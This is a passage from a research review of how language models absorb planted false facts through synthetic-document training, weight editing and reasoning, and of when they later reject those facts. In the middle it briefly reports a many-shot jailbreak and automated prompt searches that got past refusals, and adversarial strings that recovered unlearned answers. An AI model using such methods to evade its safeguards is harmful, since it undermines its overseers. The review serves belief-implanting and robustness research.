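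Teaching models about SDF did not reduce their agreement with the false facts they were trained on. In one experiment, the researchers put Wang and colleagues' account of SDF in the system prompt of trained models, after removing references to the facts they were testing. In another, they trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of that account before teaching them a false fact. Evidently, a model can know about SDF in general without being able to identify which of its own beliefs came from it.

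### Asking for criticism

Some of the clearest self-contradictions came when models were asked to criticise their own answers. The researchers first obtained an answer that stated the new fact, then asked the model to identify anything false in it and answer the original question again, and scored the new answer. For most facts, the trained models failed to find the falsehood, but for egregious facts, their agreement with the new fact fell substantially.

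In one failure, the Kansas model was told that another model with false beliefs had written the text. It raised a confused objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the actual error and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

Slocum and colleagues also told the model in one version of the test that it had written the answer itself, and in another that a different model had. In some cases, attributing the answer to a different model moderately improved the model's ability to spot the false claim. This could be because the model tends to stand by its own earlier answers, although the researchers did not test that explanation. If it is right, a model that defends a new fact in conversation may be doing so partly because it has already stated it.

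### Comparing two accounts

The side-by-side comparison was even harder, and neither training nor prompting produced high agreement with egregious facts. This repeats Wang and colleagues' main result with a larger set of facts and a stronger prompting baseline.

For egregious facts, the trained model behaves in this test much like a model that was only told the fact in its prompt. The two differ more clearly on plausible facts, where the prompted model tends to return to the old belief when challenged and the trained model does not.

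### A four-turn debate

In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the new fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions to persuade the other model that it was false. Trained models generally held their position, while prompted models often conceded. The trained models also often tried to persuade Claude, citing supporting details from the false world they had learned about.

Holding out may be easier than it sounds, because the published Kansas debate was more a test of whether the trained model would yield to pressure than of whether it would yield to evidence. The opponent did not mention the real result. It argued that a margin of four percentage points was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects, and by its third challenge it was itself referring to the amendment's "narrow passage". The trained model replied that high turnout in rural counties had offset the opposition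 in the suburbs.

Slocum and colleagues also confronted trained models with facts about the outside world that contradicted what they had learned. The models usually made up a way to reconcile the two, often with a vague remark that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". This is evidence against the view that a trained model always retains the correct fact and will state it when challenged. A chatbot's tendency to defend its previous answers may partly explain the result, but it cannot fully explain it, because the prompted model often abandoned the same claims in debate.

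### What the prompts that lead to denial have in common

Stating a new fact in the system prompt of a model already trained on it marginally raised the model's agreement for subtle and before-cutoff facts. For egregious facts, agreement fell significantly, even though the prompt argued for the fact and gave no hint that anything was wrong.

The table compares the prompts used on models trained on egregious facts.

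| Prompt | States the new fact | Invites doubt | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | No | No | High for some facts, lower for others |
| Two-option question | Briefly | No | Similar to open questions |
| Warning about false training | No | Yes | Slightly lower than on open questions |
| System prompt arguing for the fact | Yes | No | Significantly lower than without it |
| Request for criticism | Yes | Yes | Substantially lower than on open questions |
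| Two full descriptions | At length | Yes | Low |

A warning about false training barely lowers agreement, so doubt alone has little effect. Mentioning the claim is not enough either, since two-option questions do not produce many more denials than open ones. Agreement falls most when the model's context contains a fuller statement of the claim. This may be because an open question about gravity calls up the formula the model learned most recently, while a passage arguing for an inverse cube law also calls up everything else the model knows about gravity. In the log-odds formula, such a passage would either lower the prior or reduce the share of the training that carries over.

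The experiments do not settle this, because the prompts differ in several ways at once. For instance, the side-by-side comparison includes a description of the real world and a request for reasoning, while a two-option question includes neither. A cleaner experiment would keep the question fixed and separately vary the length of the claim, whether the prompt hints at an error, and whether the model has a chance to reason.

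### Pretence and buried knowledge

A model that pretends to accept a claim may also contradict itself when asked for its real opinion. To separate pretence from learning, Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on a false fact to pretend the fact was true. They then set up situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, so that keeping up the pretence conflicted with the model's safety training. On subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model agreed with the false fact far less often than the trained model did.

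This makes pretence an unlikely explanation for how trained models treat those two classes. The evidence against pretence is weaker for egregious facts, which account for most of the self-contradictions, because Slocum and colleagues report no such gap for them.

Wang and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by breaking a model's safety training. They taught Haiku false information about four dangerous subjects, including how to produce the poison ricin, then got past its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. The model almost always gave the false information instead of what it had known before. It also did so every time an automated search found a prompt that broke the refusals. The attacks therefore did not bring back the old knowledge, although neither involved asking the model to compare the false account with the true one.

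Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models further on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and agreement with the new facts did not decline. If the models had learned the new facts only superficially and kept their old beliefs, this unrelated training might have brought the old beliefs back.

### Declining to answer about recent events

Facts from after a model's training cutoff lead to a different failure. On open questions about them, the trained models still sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that the event was after their cutoff. They did this about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% before training. Wang and colleagues had reported the same rates, and the models they tested also gave this reason for some events before the cutoff.

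This kind of refusal conflicts with what the model has learned, though it doesn't deny the new fact. It probably comes from another old belief, about when the model's training data end. Chat models learn roughly when that is, and the synthetic documents describe an event without correcting the date. A model can therefore learn about an event in December 2024 and still treat that month as later than its training data.

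Both groups calculated agreement only from the questions the model answered. Suppose a model declines a fifth of the questions and gives the new fact in 90% of its answers. Its reported agreement is 90%, but it states the new fact for only 72% of all the questions. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to keep a chatbot up to date.

After-cutoff facts are also poor evidence about how models revise beliefs, because the model often preferred the false version before training. At least one after-cutoff item in Slocum and colleagues' published list, on the attacks on Minnesota state lawmakers in June 2025, describes the event as it actually happened. High agreement with these items therefore mainly shows that SDF can add information that conflicts little with what the model already believes.

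Wang and colleagues trained models on either real articles about true events after the models' training cutoff or synthetic documents with the same total number of tokens. The models learned the events about as well from the synthetic documents, so the machine-written style does not appear to hinder learning.

### Predicting which facts will fail

Slocum and colleagues also tested how well a fact's prior predicts the success of training. They measured the prior by giving the untrained model two-option questions and scaling the probabilities of the two options to add up to one. On a single question, the prior is

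p = P(new fact) / (P(new fact) + P(old belief))

They averaged the logarithms of these values over the questions about each fact, then fitted an S-shaped curve that used this average to predict agreement after training. For most of their tests, r² was near 0.6, so the prior accounted for about 60% of the fact-to-fact variation in agreement.

Under the log-odds formula, the curve should be S-shaped if training shifts every fact by a similar amount. The remaining 40% of the variance could reflect differences in the documents, how closely a fact is tied to other knowledge, or how well a handful of questions measures the prior. With only 24 facts, r² is also uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

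The model's own ratings of each fact, from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), predicted its agreement after training only weakly, and much less well than the probabilities of its answers did. This fits Hase and colleagues' point that a model's stated confidence need not match those probabilities.

The result supports the view that a weak prior makes a fact hard to teach. It is less direct evidence about self-contradiction, which is a difference between the same model's scores on two tests. The formula predicts that this difference is largest for facts plausible enough to pass on direct questions but too implausible to pass under criticism. Checking this would require plotting each fact's prior against the difference between its two scores, whereas Slocum and colleagues predicted each score separately.

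### Larger models

Neither group found that larger models reject false facts more often, although larger models know more and usually reason better. Wang and colleagues taught their egregious facts to Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and overall agreement stayed roughly constant across the three. They repeated the test on GPT models and on a series of models that shared a design and training data and differed only in size. In every series, agreement on two-option questions and in the side-by-side comparison either stayed level or rose.

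Slocum and colleagues taught six facts to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Agreement on open questions was close to its maximum at every size. On two-option questions and in the comparison, larger models agreed with the new facts more often. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from a small amount of fine-tuning data. In the log-odds formula, this would mean that the shift from training grows at least as fast as the resistance of the old belief.

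OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series had the strongest results, and its largest model had the strongest within the series. Slocum and colleagues had to train these models on synthetic conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents, so the comparison with other model families is not exact.

The trend is real but rests on limited evidence. Only two of the six facts were egregious. The researchers had refined their method on Llama 3 70B, which showed the highest agreement within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Agreement on the two harder tests was sometimes about 20% lower for Gemma and for Qwen 3 without written reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are evidence against the idea that contradictions disappear or multiply simply because a model gets larger, but they cannot show what a much more capable model would do with a false law of physics.

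### Reversals after a web search

The trained models were most likely to abandon the new fact when given detailed evidence against it. Slocum and colleagues placed them in a simulated task and wrote the beginning of a reply in which the model had searched the web and found the full description of the real world. Agreement with the new fact then fell substantially, which might suggest that the model had known the truth all along and only needed a reason to state it.

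A control experiment undermines that reading. The researchers gave the original, untrained model the same kind of search result, but with the description of the false world. The model shifted strongly towards the false fact, and for most classes of fact it shifted about as far as the trained model had when given true evidence. Models give great weight to search results, true or false, so a reversal after a search does not prove hidden disbelief. Showing hidden disbelief would require a trained model to give up the new fact more readily than an untrained model gives up something it learned in pretraining.

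The same description had the least influence in the system prompt and the most as a web document. Evidence from a user had an intermediate influence, which grew as the user sounded more confident and authoritative. Wang and colleagues had also put the true description in the system prompt. Most answers to two-option questions then switched to the old belief, but answers to open questions and in the side-by-side comparison changed much less.

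Anyone who plants a false fact in a model as a safety measure may care less about why the model reverses its answer than about whether it does. Wang and colleagues warn that a model working as an agent, with regular access to outside information, might gradually correct the false belief. Telling such a model to doubt itself has little effect, but a single detailed page that contradicts the planted fact may be enough to change its answer.

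## Tests of models whose weights were edited directly

Direct weight editing is meant to teach a model a new fact with one calculation instead of training on thousands of synthetic documents. It succeeds nearly every time on the usual tests, but edited models often return to the old answer when the question changes slightly.

### How an edit ties a subject to an answer

A model normally completes the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". Suppose an editing program has to change the answer to "English". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that many current editing programs share. The program looks for the token and layer where changing the activations most affects the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". At that token, a weight matrix W in the chosen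 layer receives activations k and outputs Wk. The program uses gradient descent to find activations m that would lead the later layers to produce "English". It then computes a change Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k is close to m.

If the editor had nothing else to protect, the smallest change that worked would be

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The matrix's output for a different input k′ would then change by (m − Wk) × (k · k′)/(k · k). A prompt that produces similar activations at the subject's name would get most of this change, while one that produces very different activations might get almost none. Editing methods are also designed to leave unrelated inputs unaffected, which is why *AlphaEdit* (2024) uses the Wikipedia sample.

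This calculation specifies when to produce "English" but not when "English" would be wrong. The editor also doesn't look for other parts of the model that lead to "French", although Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that led to the same answer for most prompts.

### Why the usual score is too high

The standard measure of an edit is its efficacy, the rate at which the model gives the new answer to the edited question. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured efficacy after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edits replaced the model's answers to questions from ZsRE, a standard collection for testing editors, with its reference answers. For example, the unedited model named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit taught it the correct name, John Russell Hind. Most of the new facts were therefore corrections,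 unlike the cubic law of gravity.

Many studies grade weight edits with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier words of the answer while grading the next one. If the correct answer is "John Russell Hind", a model that would have started with "Aubert" is still given "John Russell" before it has to produce "Hind". Without teacher forcing, the model has to continue from its own words, and a wrong start usually makes the whole answer wrong.

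Teacher forcing raises scores mainly when graders give credit for partly correct answers. If every token had to be right, a model that passed with the correct preceding tokens supplied would also have written the same answer unaided, although it might not have stopped in the right place. AlphaEdit scored 96.16% with teacher forcing and 78% without it. The grader appears to have given partial credit, because counting only wholly correct answers to 1,000 questions would produce a multiple of 0.1%.

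Even the unedited model scored 46% with teacher forcing, so a high score is weak evidence of a successful edit. Without teacher forcing, the unedited model gave the new answer 18% of the time. This is surprising because Gu and colleagues had kept only questions where the model repeated its old answer after reading passages it had written to support that answer. Some of the old beliefs evidently depended on how the researchers asked.

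### Choosing between the old and new answers

Gu and colleagues then showed the model the old and new answers side by side and asked it to pick one by letter. One version offered only these two options, and the other added "I am uncertain". They define surface compliance as producing the new answer without teacher forcing but failing to choose it in this test. In their example, an edited model produces the new answer, that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe", but then chooses the old one, "New Gods".

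They compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit and UltraEdit, two editors that convert a requested edit directly into a weight update. Gu and Huang had helped develop UltraEdit.

| Model | New answer, with teacher forcing | New answer, without teacher forcing | New answer chosen beside the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
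| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Results differed among the three editors. AlphaEdit's model chose the new answer about as often as it produced it unaided, though the two may still have disagreed on individual edits. RLEdit's model produced the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time. If both figures cover all 1,000 edits, at least 30.6% of the edits must have shown surface compliance. The same subtraction gives at least 21.2% for UltraEdit.

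Gu and colleagues do not say which version of the test produced the figures in the last column, but the two-option version seems more likely. In a separate check, the unedited model chose the new answer 38–41% of the time with two options and 50–51% with the uncertain option added. The table's 33.7% is closer to the two-option result. Their discussion of both versions also says that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model and chose the uncertain option much more often, but in the table both are slightly above it.

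Multiple-choice tests have biases, because models can favour an option for its position or change their answers when the instructions change slightly. In the same check, swapping the order of the answers changed the unedited model's average by one or two percentage points, while adding the uncertain option changed it by about ten, more than RLEdit's advantage over the unedited model. The check did not cover edited models, whose biases might differ. UltraEdit's advantage of under four points is therefore weak evidence that it changed the model's preference at all.

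Forgetting is a poor explanation for failing this test, because the test shows the model the new answer. The model may choose the old answer because RLEdit and UltraEdit barely changed the computation that compares the two answers, rather than because it recalls the edit and rejects it.

### A large margin for the new answer

Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly each edited model preferred the new answer when it saw only the question. Their likelihood margin is

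M = ln P(new answer | question) − ln P(old answer | question)

Both probabilities come from the edited model, and the old answer is the one the unedited model gave. A positive margin means the new answer is more probable than the old one. If these were the only two possible answers, M would be the log-odds of the new fact.

The average margin was 14.40 for AlphaEdit, 8.17 for RLEdit and 2.95 for UltraEdit. A margin of 8.17 means the new answer is about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model edited with RLEdit usually didn't choose the new answer when given both.

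These results are compatible because they come from different contexts. The margin compares the probabilities of words that might follow the question, such as "John Russell Hind" and "Aubert", while the choice test compares the probabilities of two letters after a prompt that also displays the old answer. An edit can make a name much more probable without making the model more likely to pick the letter beside it. In the log-odds formula, suppose the prior is −4 and the edit raises the log-odds to 8.17, a shift of 12.17. If less than about a third of that shift carries over to the choice test, the old answer remains more probable there.

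An average can also hide many failures, since a few very large positive margins can outweigh many small negative ones. UltraEdit's average margin in Qwen2.5 7B was −7.28, but the model still produced the new answer to 23% of the questions without teacher forcing, up from 13% before editing.

### Adding a passage to the question

The choice test became much harder when the prompt contained a passage supporting the old answer. When the unedited model had written the passage to support its own answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 6% of the time, down from 79%. The unedited model chose it 14% of the time with the same kind of passage, so editing had made the model less likely to choose the new answer with these passages.

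But a passage's effect on an edited model does not by itself reveal a hidden belief, because passages also change the unedited model's answers. The same caution applies to Slocum and colleagues' simulated web searches. A passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's choice of that answer from 34% to 89%, while irrelevant passages lowered it to 18%. Irrelevant passages also lowered the rate for RLEdit's model from 42% to 22%, but had less effect on AlphaEdit's model.

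Gu and colleagues also tried passages that supported a third answer, different from the old and new ones. With these passages, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 54% of the time, and more often said it was uncertain when given that option.

### Editing the same facts again

A developer who keeps a model up to date sometimes has to edit the same fact more than once. Gu and colleagues simulated this in three rounds, first teaching the model the 1,000 reference answers, then replacing them with false alternatives, and finally restoring the reference answers. After each round they measured how often the model chose the answer it had just been taught.

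| Editor | After the first edit | After the reversal | After the restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

None of the editing methods regained its first score when it was used to restore the same answers. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave lasting residues in the model, which make later changes harder. AlphaEdit provides the best evidence because its first score was the highest. UltraEdit ended close to the unedited model's starting score, at 34%.

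The experiment doesn't establish that the conflict caused the loss. By the third round each model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and AlphaEdit's scores on general tests of knowledge and language also fell as edits accumulated. A control model could receive 2,000 edits about unrelated subjects before learning the original 1,000 facts. If it did just as badly, the number of edits would explain the result. The scores after the reversal may also have been low because of a difference in prior probabilities, if the false alternatives started out less likely than the reference answers.

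### Prompts that bring back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a failure they call superficial editing. An edited model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. For example, a model edited to complete "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" may answer "Joe Biden" if the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They also tried starting the prompt with the old answer repeated several times, and with a short Wikipedia summary about it.

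In Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit passed the ordinary efficacy test on every fact from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false edits. But the old answer returned in 73% of cases after a Wikipedia summary, 68% after repetition and 35% after a question. These percentages do not show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test only from cases where such a prompt had already defeated an edit made by at least one of three other methods.

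Fine-tuned models can also return to the old answer. A model trained with a simple fine-tuning method and tested on the same cases did so after 49% of the Wikipedia summaries. On the ZsRE questions it did so 68% of the time, more often than models changed by any of the direct editors. SDF trains on thousands of varied documents, while this method trains on the edit itself, so the result may not apply to SDF.

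To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on a plain prompt and on the same prompt with added text. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying activations from earlier layers at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less probable. Copying them from later layers at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

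Xie and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the model into probabilities for the next token. The added text weakened the new answer at the subject's name, but the old answer did not overtake it there. The old answer entered later, through certain attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. When they switched off the most active of these heads in a Llama model edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still ahead, so these heads explained only part of the reversal.

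An attention head's output can be written as a weighted sum of fixed directions. Xie and colleagues selected the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old answer. In one prominent head, decoding those directions alone put the old answer among the five most probable tokens in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%. Removing the top 10% of directions lowered the old answer's final probability from 61% to 49%.

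Xie and colleagues interpret these directions as carrying the model's original knowledge. The heads may instead have copied the old answer from the prompt, since a prompt that repeats the answer or asks about it contains it. Adding an unrelated third answer to the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

Their work on unlearning, which means training a model to withhold information, somewhat supports the knowledge explanation. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made Llama 3.2 3B output answers it had been trained to withhold, and similar late heads were active. Such strings need not contain the answer, though this test covered only 50 cases. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) reversed most ROME and MEMIT edits by removing a small shared set of the edited weights, which also suggests that the old facts survive.

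### Negated sentences and judgements of truth

Liu and colleagues suspected that editing methods succeed by linking a name to an output, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. They compared this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. They tested nine editing methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, normally making 2,000 edits for each of four collections of facts. They added two tests to the usual one.

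In one test, a model edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English had to complete the negated sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". In the other, a model had to judge whether a full statement of the new fact was true or false. The table gives AlphaEdit's results in Llama. A good edit should score high on the original sentence and the truth judgement but low on the negated sentence.

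| Collection | New answer to the original sentence | New answer to the negated sentence | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |

On three of the collections, the model often completed the negated sentence with the answer it had just learned. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" literally denies the new fact, but the model isn't returning to "French". The edit makes "English" so likely after the name that the model often produces it even after "not". The reverse experiment supports this explanation. After AlphaEdit taught the model that the languages or other details in Multi-CounterFact were *not* the new answers, it still completed 83% of the original sentences with those answers.

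The failure occurs partly because these models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the activations at "Darrieux" are identical whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edited matrix therefore sends the same signal towards "English" in both cases, and only later computation can account for the negation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the editors fail badly on negated sentences, but on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the wrong completion no more than about 8% of the time with any editor. Their tables cover only edited models. An unedited model might sometimes complete the negated sentence with "French" too, so it is hard to know how much of the problem editing causes.

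The true-or-false test is closer to the self-contradiction in the gravity model. After Qwen was edited with AlphaEdit, it gave the new answer to 86% of the original Multi-CounterFact sentences but judged only 31% of the tested statements true. This is the same problem as surface compliance, since the edit makes the word "English" more likely but the test requires the answer "true". However, AlphaEdit showed no drop on Wiki-Counterfact in Llama.

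The scoring also understates how often an edited model accepts the new fact across all statements. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after editing, because those answers could not be credited to the edit. By the rule they describe, statements that changed from true to false still counted as failures.

### Larger models and more complex facts

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in these three sets of tests had 14 billion. Many of the edits are arbitrary. For example, one edit changes a French actress's native language to English but adds nothing about her childhood to make that plausible. The model may return to its old answer because the edit is weak, or because the rest of what it learned still points to French. Single-word and single-letter answers also don't show what happens during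 written reasoning, where edits can fail too.

Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same detailed false facts they had taught through documents. They entered each fact as a list of single-sentence claims. The edited model often learned one part or consequence of a fact but not a coherent account of the whole. It generally failed to use the new fact in practical tasks and did poorly when challenged.

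Slocum and colleagues tried making edits for many versions of each claim, but this did not consistently improve the results, and SDF still performed far better. The larger model and fuller description therefore did not make AlphaEdit effective, though this was an unusually demanding use of a method designed for simple associations.

Part of the difficulty was deciding how much context to include in each sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment or connect the result with the rest of the Kansas story. Adding the year, state and subject makes the sentence clear to a reader, but a long introduction can tie the edit to that particular wording instead of to the amendment. This happens because AlphaEdit takes its key from the activations at the subject's last token, which also reflect all the words before it. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with short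 subjects and endings placed close together, and just enough context for each sentence to make sense alone.

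## What written reasoning shows: recalling the new fact and then rejecting it

Gao and colleagues published reasoning traces in which Qwen3-32B states a fact it has just learned, calls it fictional and returns to its old belief. They were studying why models can often repeat a new fact but not use it. For example, a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is the UK's Prime Minister may be unable to name the Prime Minister's wife.

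### Teaching facts through stories and questions

Gao and colleagues first had Gemini 3 turn each new fact into a short news story explaining how it came about. For the claim that baseball began in Japan, the story describes archaeologists finding rulebooks from 1630. The model they were training then wrote questions that required both the new fact and something it already knew. For the claim that Robert Sterling is the new chief executive of McDonald's, one question was what slogan the company he leads uses.

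Two copies of the model then worked on these questions. The teacher read the story first, while the student saw only the question in nine cases out of ten. Training adjusted a LoRA correction in the student to reduce

D(p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q))

where c is the story, q the question, r the response, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both copies give every response the same probability. To match the teacher, the student has to store in its weights what the teacher can read. In one version the student imitated only the teacher's final answers, and in another it imitated the reasoning traces as well.

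The researchers compared two main collections of facts. FictBio contains 38 realistic updates, such as a new head of government, and uses invented people the model knows nothing about. MQuAKE-CF contains 341 largely arbitrary changes to facts about real people, places and works. Gao and colleagues had already removed its most absurd items, such as countries moved to another continent and spouses who lived centuries apart.

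The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-32B answered in line with the new facts.

| Facts and questions | Trained on answers, no written reasoning | Trained on answers, with written reasoning | Trained on traces, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, direct | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Realistic, multi-step | 93.8 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| Realistic, combining several new facts | 71.9 | 99.0 | 58.3 |
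| Arbitrary, direct | 98.6 | 72.3 | 97.9 |
| Arbitrary, multi-step | 89.0 | 43.6 | 83.0 |

With realistic facts, reasoning did no harm and greatly helped on the 32 questions that combined several updates. With arbitrary facts, reasoning lowered the score of the model trained on answers by about a quarter on direct questions and by half on multi-step ones. The drop may be larger on multi-step questions because the same failure can occur more than once, as a question in MQuAKE-CF can depend on up to four new facts. If the model had an independent 72.3% chance of using each new fact, it would correctly answer 52% of questions with two new facts and 38% of those with three. Its actual score on multi-step questions, 43.6%, lies between these figures.

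### Two reversals

In one of the published traces, the model answered a question about the official language of the country whose citizen wrote the manga *Naruto*. It had learned that Japan's official language is Swedish. It first named the wrong author, then corrected itself and settled on Japan. It recalled that the language was Swedish and gave that as the answer. In the next sentence it wrote that "in reality" the language is Japanese. It decided that Swedish could be right only in a fictional scenario and gave Japanese as its final answer.

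The other question is about the citizenship of Harry Kendall Thaw's partner. Thaw was an American who died in 1947. The model had learned that he was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, a Bollywood director born after Thaw's death, and that Bhardwaj was a citizen of Jamaica. It recalled both facts and concluded that the answer was Jamaica. It then considered whether this was fictional, recalled that Thaw's wife was Evelyn Nesbit, and gave the United States as its answer.

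Neither prompt contained the new facts, so the model must have retrieved them from its weights. That rules out the two simpler explanations for these answers: that training failed to store the facts, or that the question failed to prompt the model to recall them.

In both traces, the model also described the new fact as information it had been given, although the prompt contained no such information. This may come from the training, since a tenth of the examples did show the student the story, along with a statement that the news superseded its earlier knowledge. A model may reject a claim more readily if it recalls it as something a user supplied rather than as general knowledge. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the model raised the possibility of a fictional scenario when nobody had mentioned one.

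Gao and colleagues do not count how many of the wrong answers follow this pattern, and some of their traces went wrong in other ways. A model trained on traces had learned that the British monarch was Sebastian I. When asked about the head of state of the journalist Johann Hari's country, it wrote about a news article on Austria's president, dismissed the article as irrelevant, and answered King Charles III without mentioning Sebastian. A model trained by simple fine-tuning recalled Estonia's new president, Marek Lepp, but treated the fact as out of date rather than false, placing his term in 2016–2021 and naming someone else as the current president.

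### What training on answers leaves out

The student that learned from answers was trained on examples with an empty reasoning section followed by the answer. This made "Swedish" likely immediately after a question, but gave the model no practice at continuing after its reasoning had also mentioned "Japanese". The training also did not teach it to discount its own remark about the real official language.

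A student trained to imitate the teacher's reasoning traces learns to mention the old belief without returning to it. In one trace, the teacher's reasoning mentions that Sundar Pichai used to be Google's chief executive and then accepts the news that Lakshmi Mittal has replaced him. On arbitrary multi-step questions, this training raised the score with reasoning from 43.6% to 83.0%.

But a student also learns the doubts its teacher expresses. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a bare statement of each fact in place of the story, and told the teacher that the statement superseded its earlier knowledge. The teacher often accepted the statement while remarking that it was probably fictional, even when it was as plausible as a new mayor of New York. When students trained on these traces reasoned in writing, they gave the new answer to only 2.2% of direct questions about arbitrary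 facts and 10.5% about realistic ones. Students trained only on the answers gave it to 14.1% and 85.1%. The traces had taught the students to accept a claim because the prompt presented it as true, and the test prompts contained no such claim.

Trace training also had a drawback with realistic facts. The students sometimes copied steps from the teacher's reasoning that were irrelevant to the new question, as in the digression about Austria. This may be why they scored 58.3% on questions combining several updates, while students trained on answers scored 99.0%.

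A model can also avoid reversals by not reasoning. After simple fine-tuning on direct questions, one model gave the new answer to 99.3% of direct questions about arbitrary facts, even in reasoning mode, because it usually left the reasoning section empty. It answered only 27.1% of the multi-step questions.

### When the model can see contrary evidence

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in models that read images. In its main example, the model receives a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the claim that the institution is Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognises the library, acknowledges the claim, and rejects it in favour of the picture.

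The clearest cases came from placing the new fact in the prompt. After either fine-tuning or LoRA, Vision-R1, a model that reasons in writing, produced no correctly formatted reasoning traces, so its reasoning about facts in its weights was hard to inspect. Huang and colleagues counted a success only if the answer matched the new fact and a second model judged that the reasoning relied on it. They separated the other pictures from those that plainly contradicted the new fact, such as a film poster showing the original title.

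With the fact in the prompt, Vision-R1 succeeded on 57.2% of ordinary pictures and 10.8% of contradictory ones. LLaVA-1.5, which writes no reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the loss is specific to models that can reason against the new fact. This is doubtful because Qwen2.5-VL, which also has no built-in written reasoning, scored lower than Vision-R1 on both, at 23.7% and 6.1%. The models may instead differ in how much weight they give the prompt relative to the picture and their training.

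A photograph is evidence, so it may be reasonable for a model to favour it over an unsupported claim. In the *Naruto* case, the prompt contained no evidence against Swedish, and the only conflict came from the model's memory. The picture experiment mixes conflict with evidence and conflict with memory, because a model needs memory to recognise a library from its walls, though much less to read a title on a poster. Asking the same questions without the pictures would show how much resistance comes from earlier learning alone.

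Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 written examples, a third of which noted that the picture contradicted the supplied fact and then followed the fact. The trained model succeeded on 96.9% of contradictory pictures, and further reinforcement learning did not raise that score. As with Gao and colleagues' traces, examples of how to resolve a conflict changed how the model resolved it. But this model retrieves each new fact into its prompt, so it has learned to follow supplied facts in general and need not have learned that any particular one is true.

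### Longer reasoning after document training

Slocum and colleagues saw far fewer reversals in the same base model, Qwen3-32B. They used SDF to teach it six false facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways. In the first three, they asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, or told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day. In the fourth, they enforced an exact number of tokens, cutting off longer traces and keeping shorter ones from ending early. In every version, they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts.

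None of the four methods consistently reduced agreement with the new facts on open questions, in any of the three classes. More reasoning was also largely ineffective when the model compared full descriptions of the true and false worlds. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself at that point.

They also found that at most 10% of traces began on one side and ended on the other. On egregious facts the model usually moved from the false claim to the truth, as in the *Naruto* trace, but on more plausible facts it usually moved from the truth to the false claim. The low rate of change means that the model's answer usually followed the side it took early in its reasoning. It does not mean that the model accepted the new fact 90% of the time, because traces in which it held the old belief throughout also count as unchanged.

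Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question deeply held beliefs. They caution that developers may later train models to question such beliefs in their reasoning, which could make planted facts less stable.

### Why the results differ

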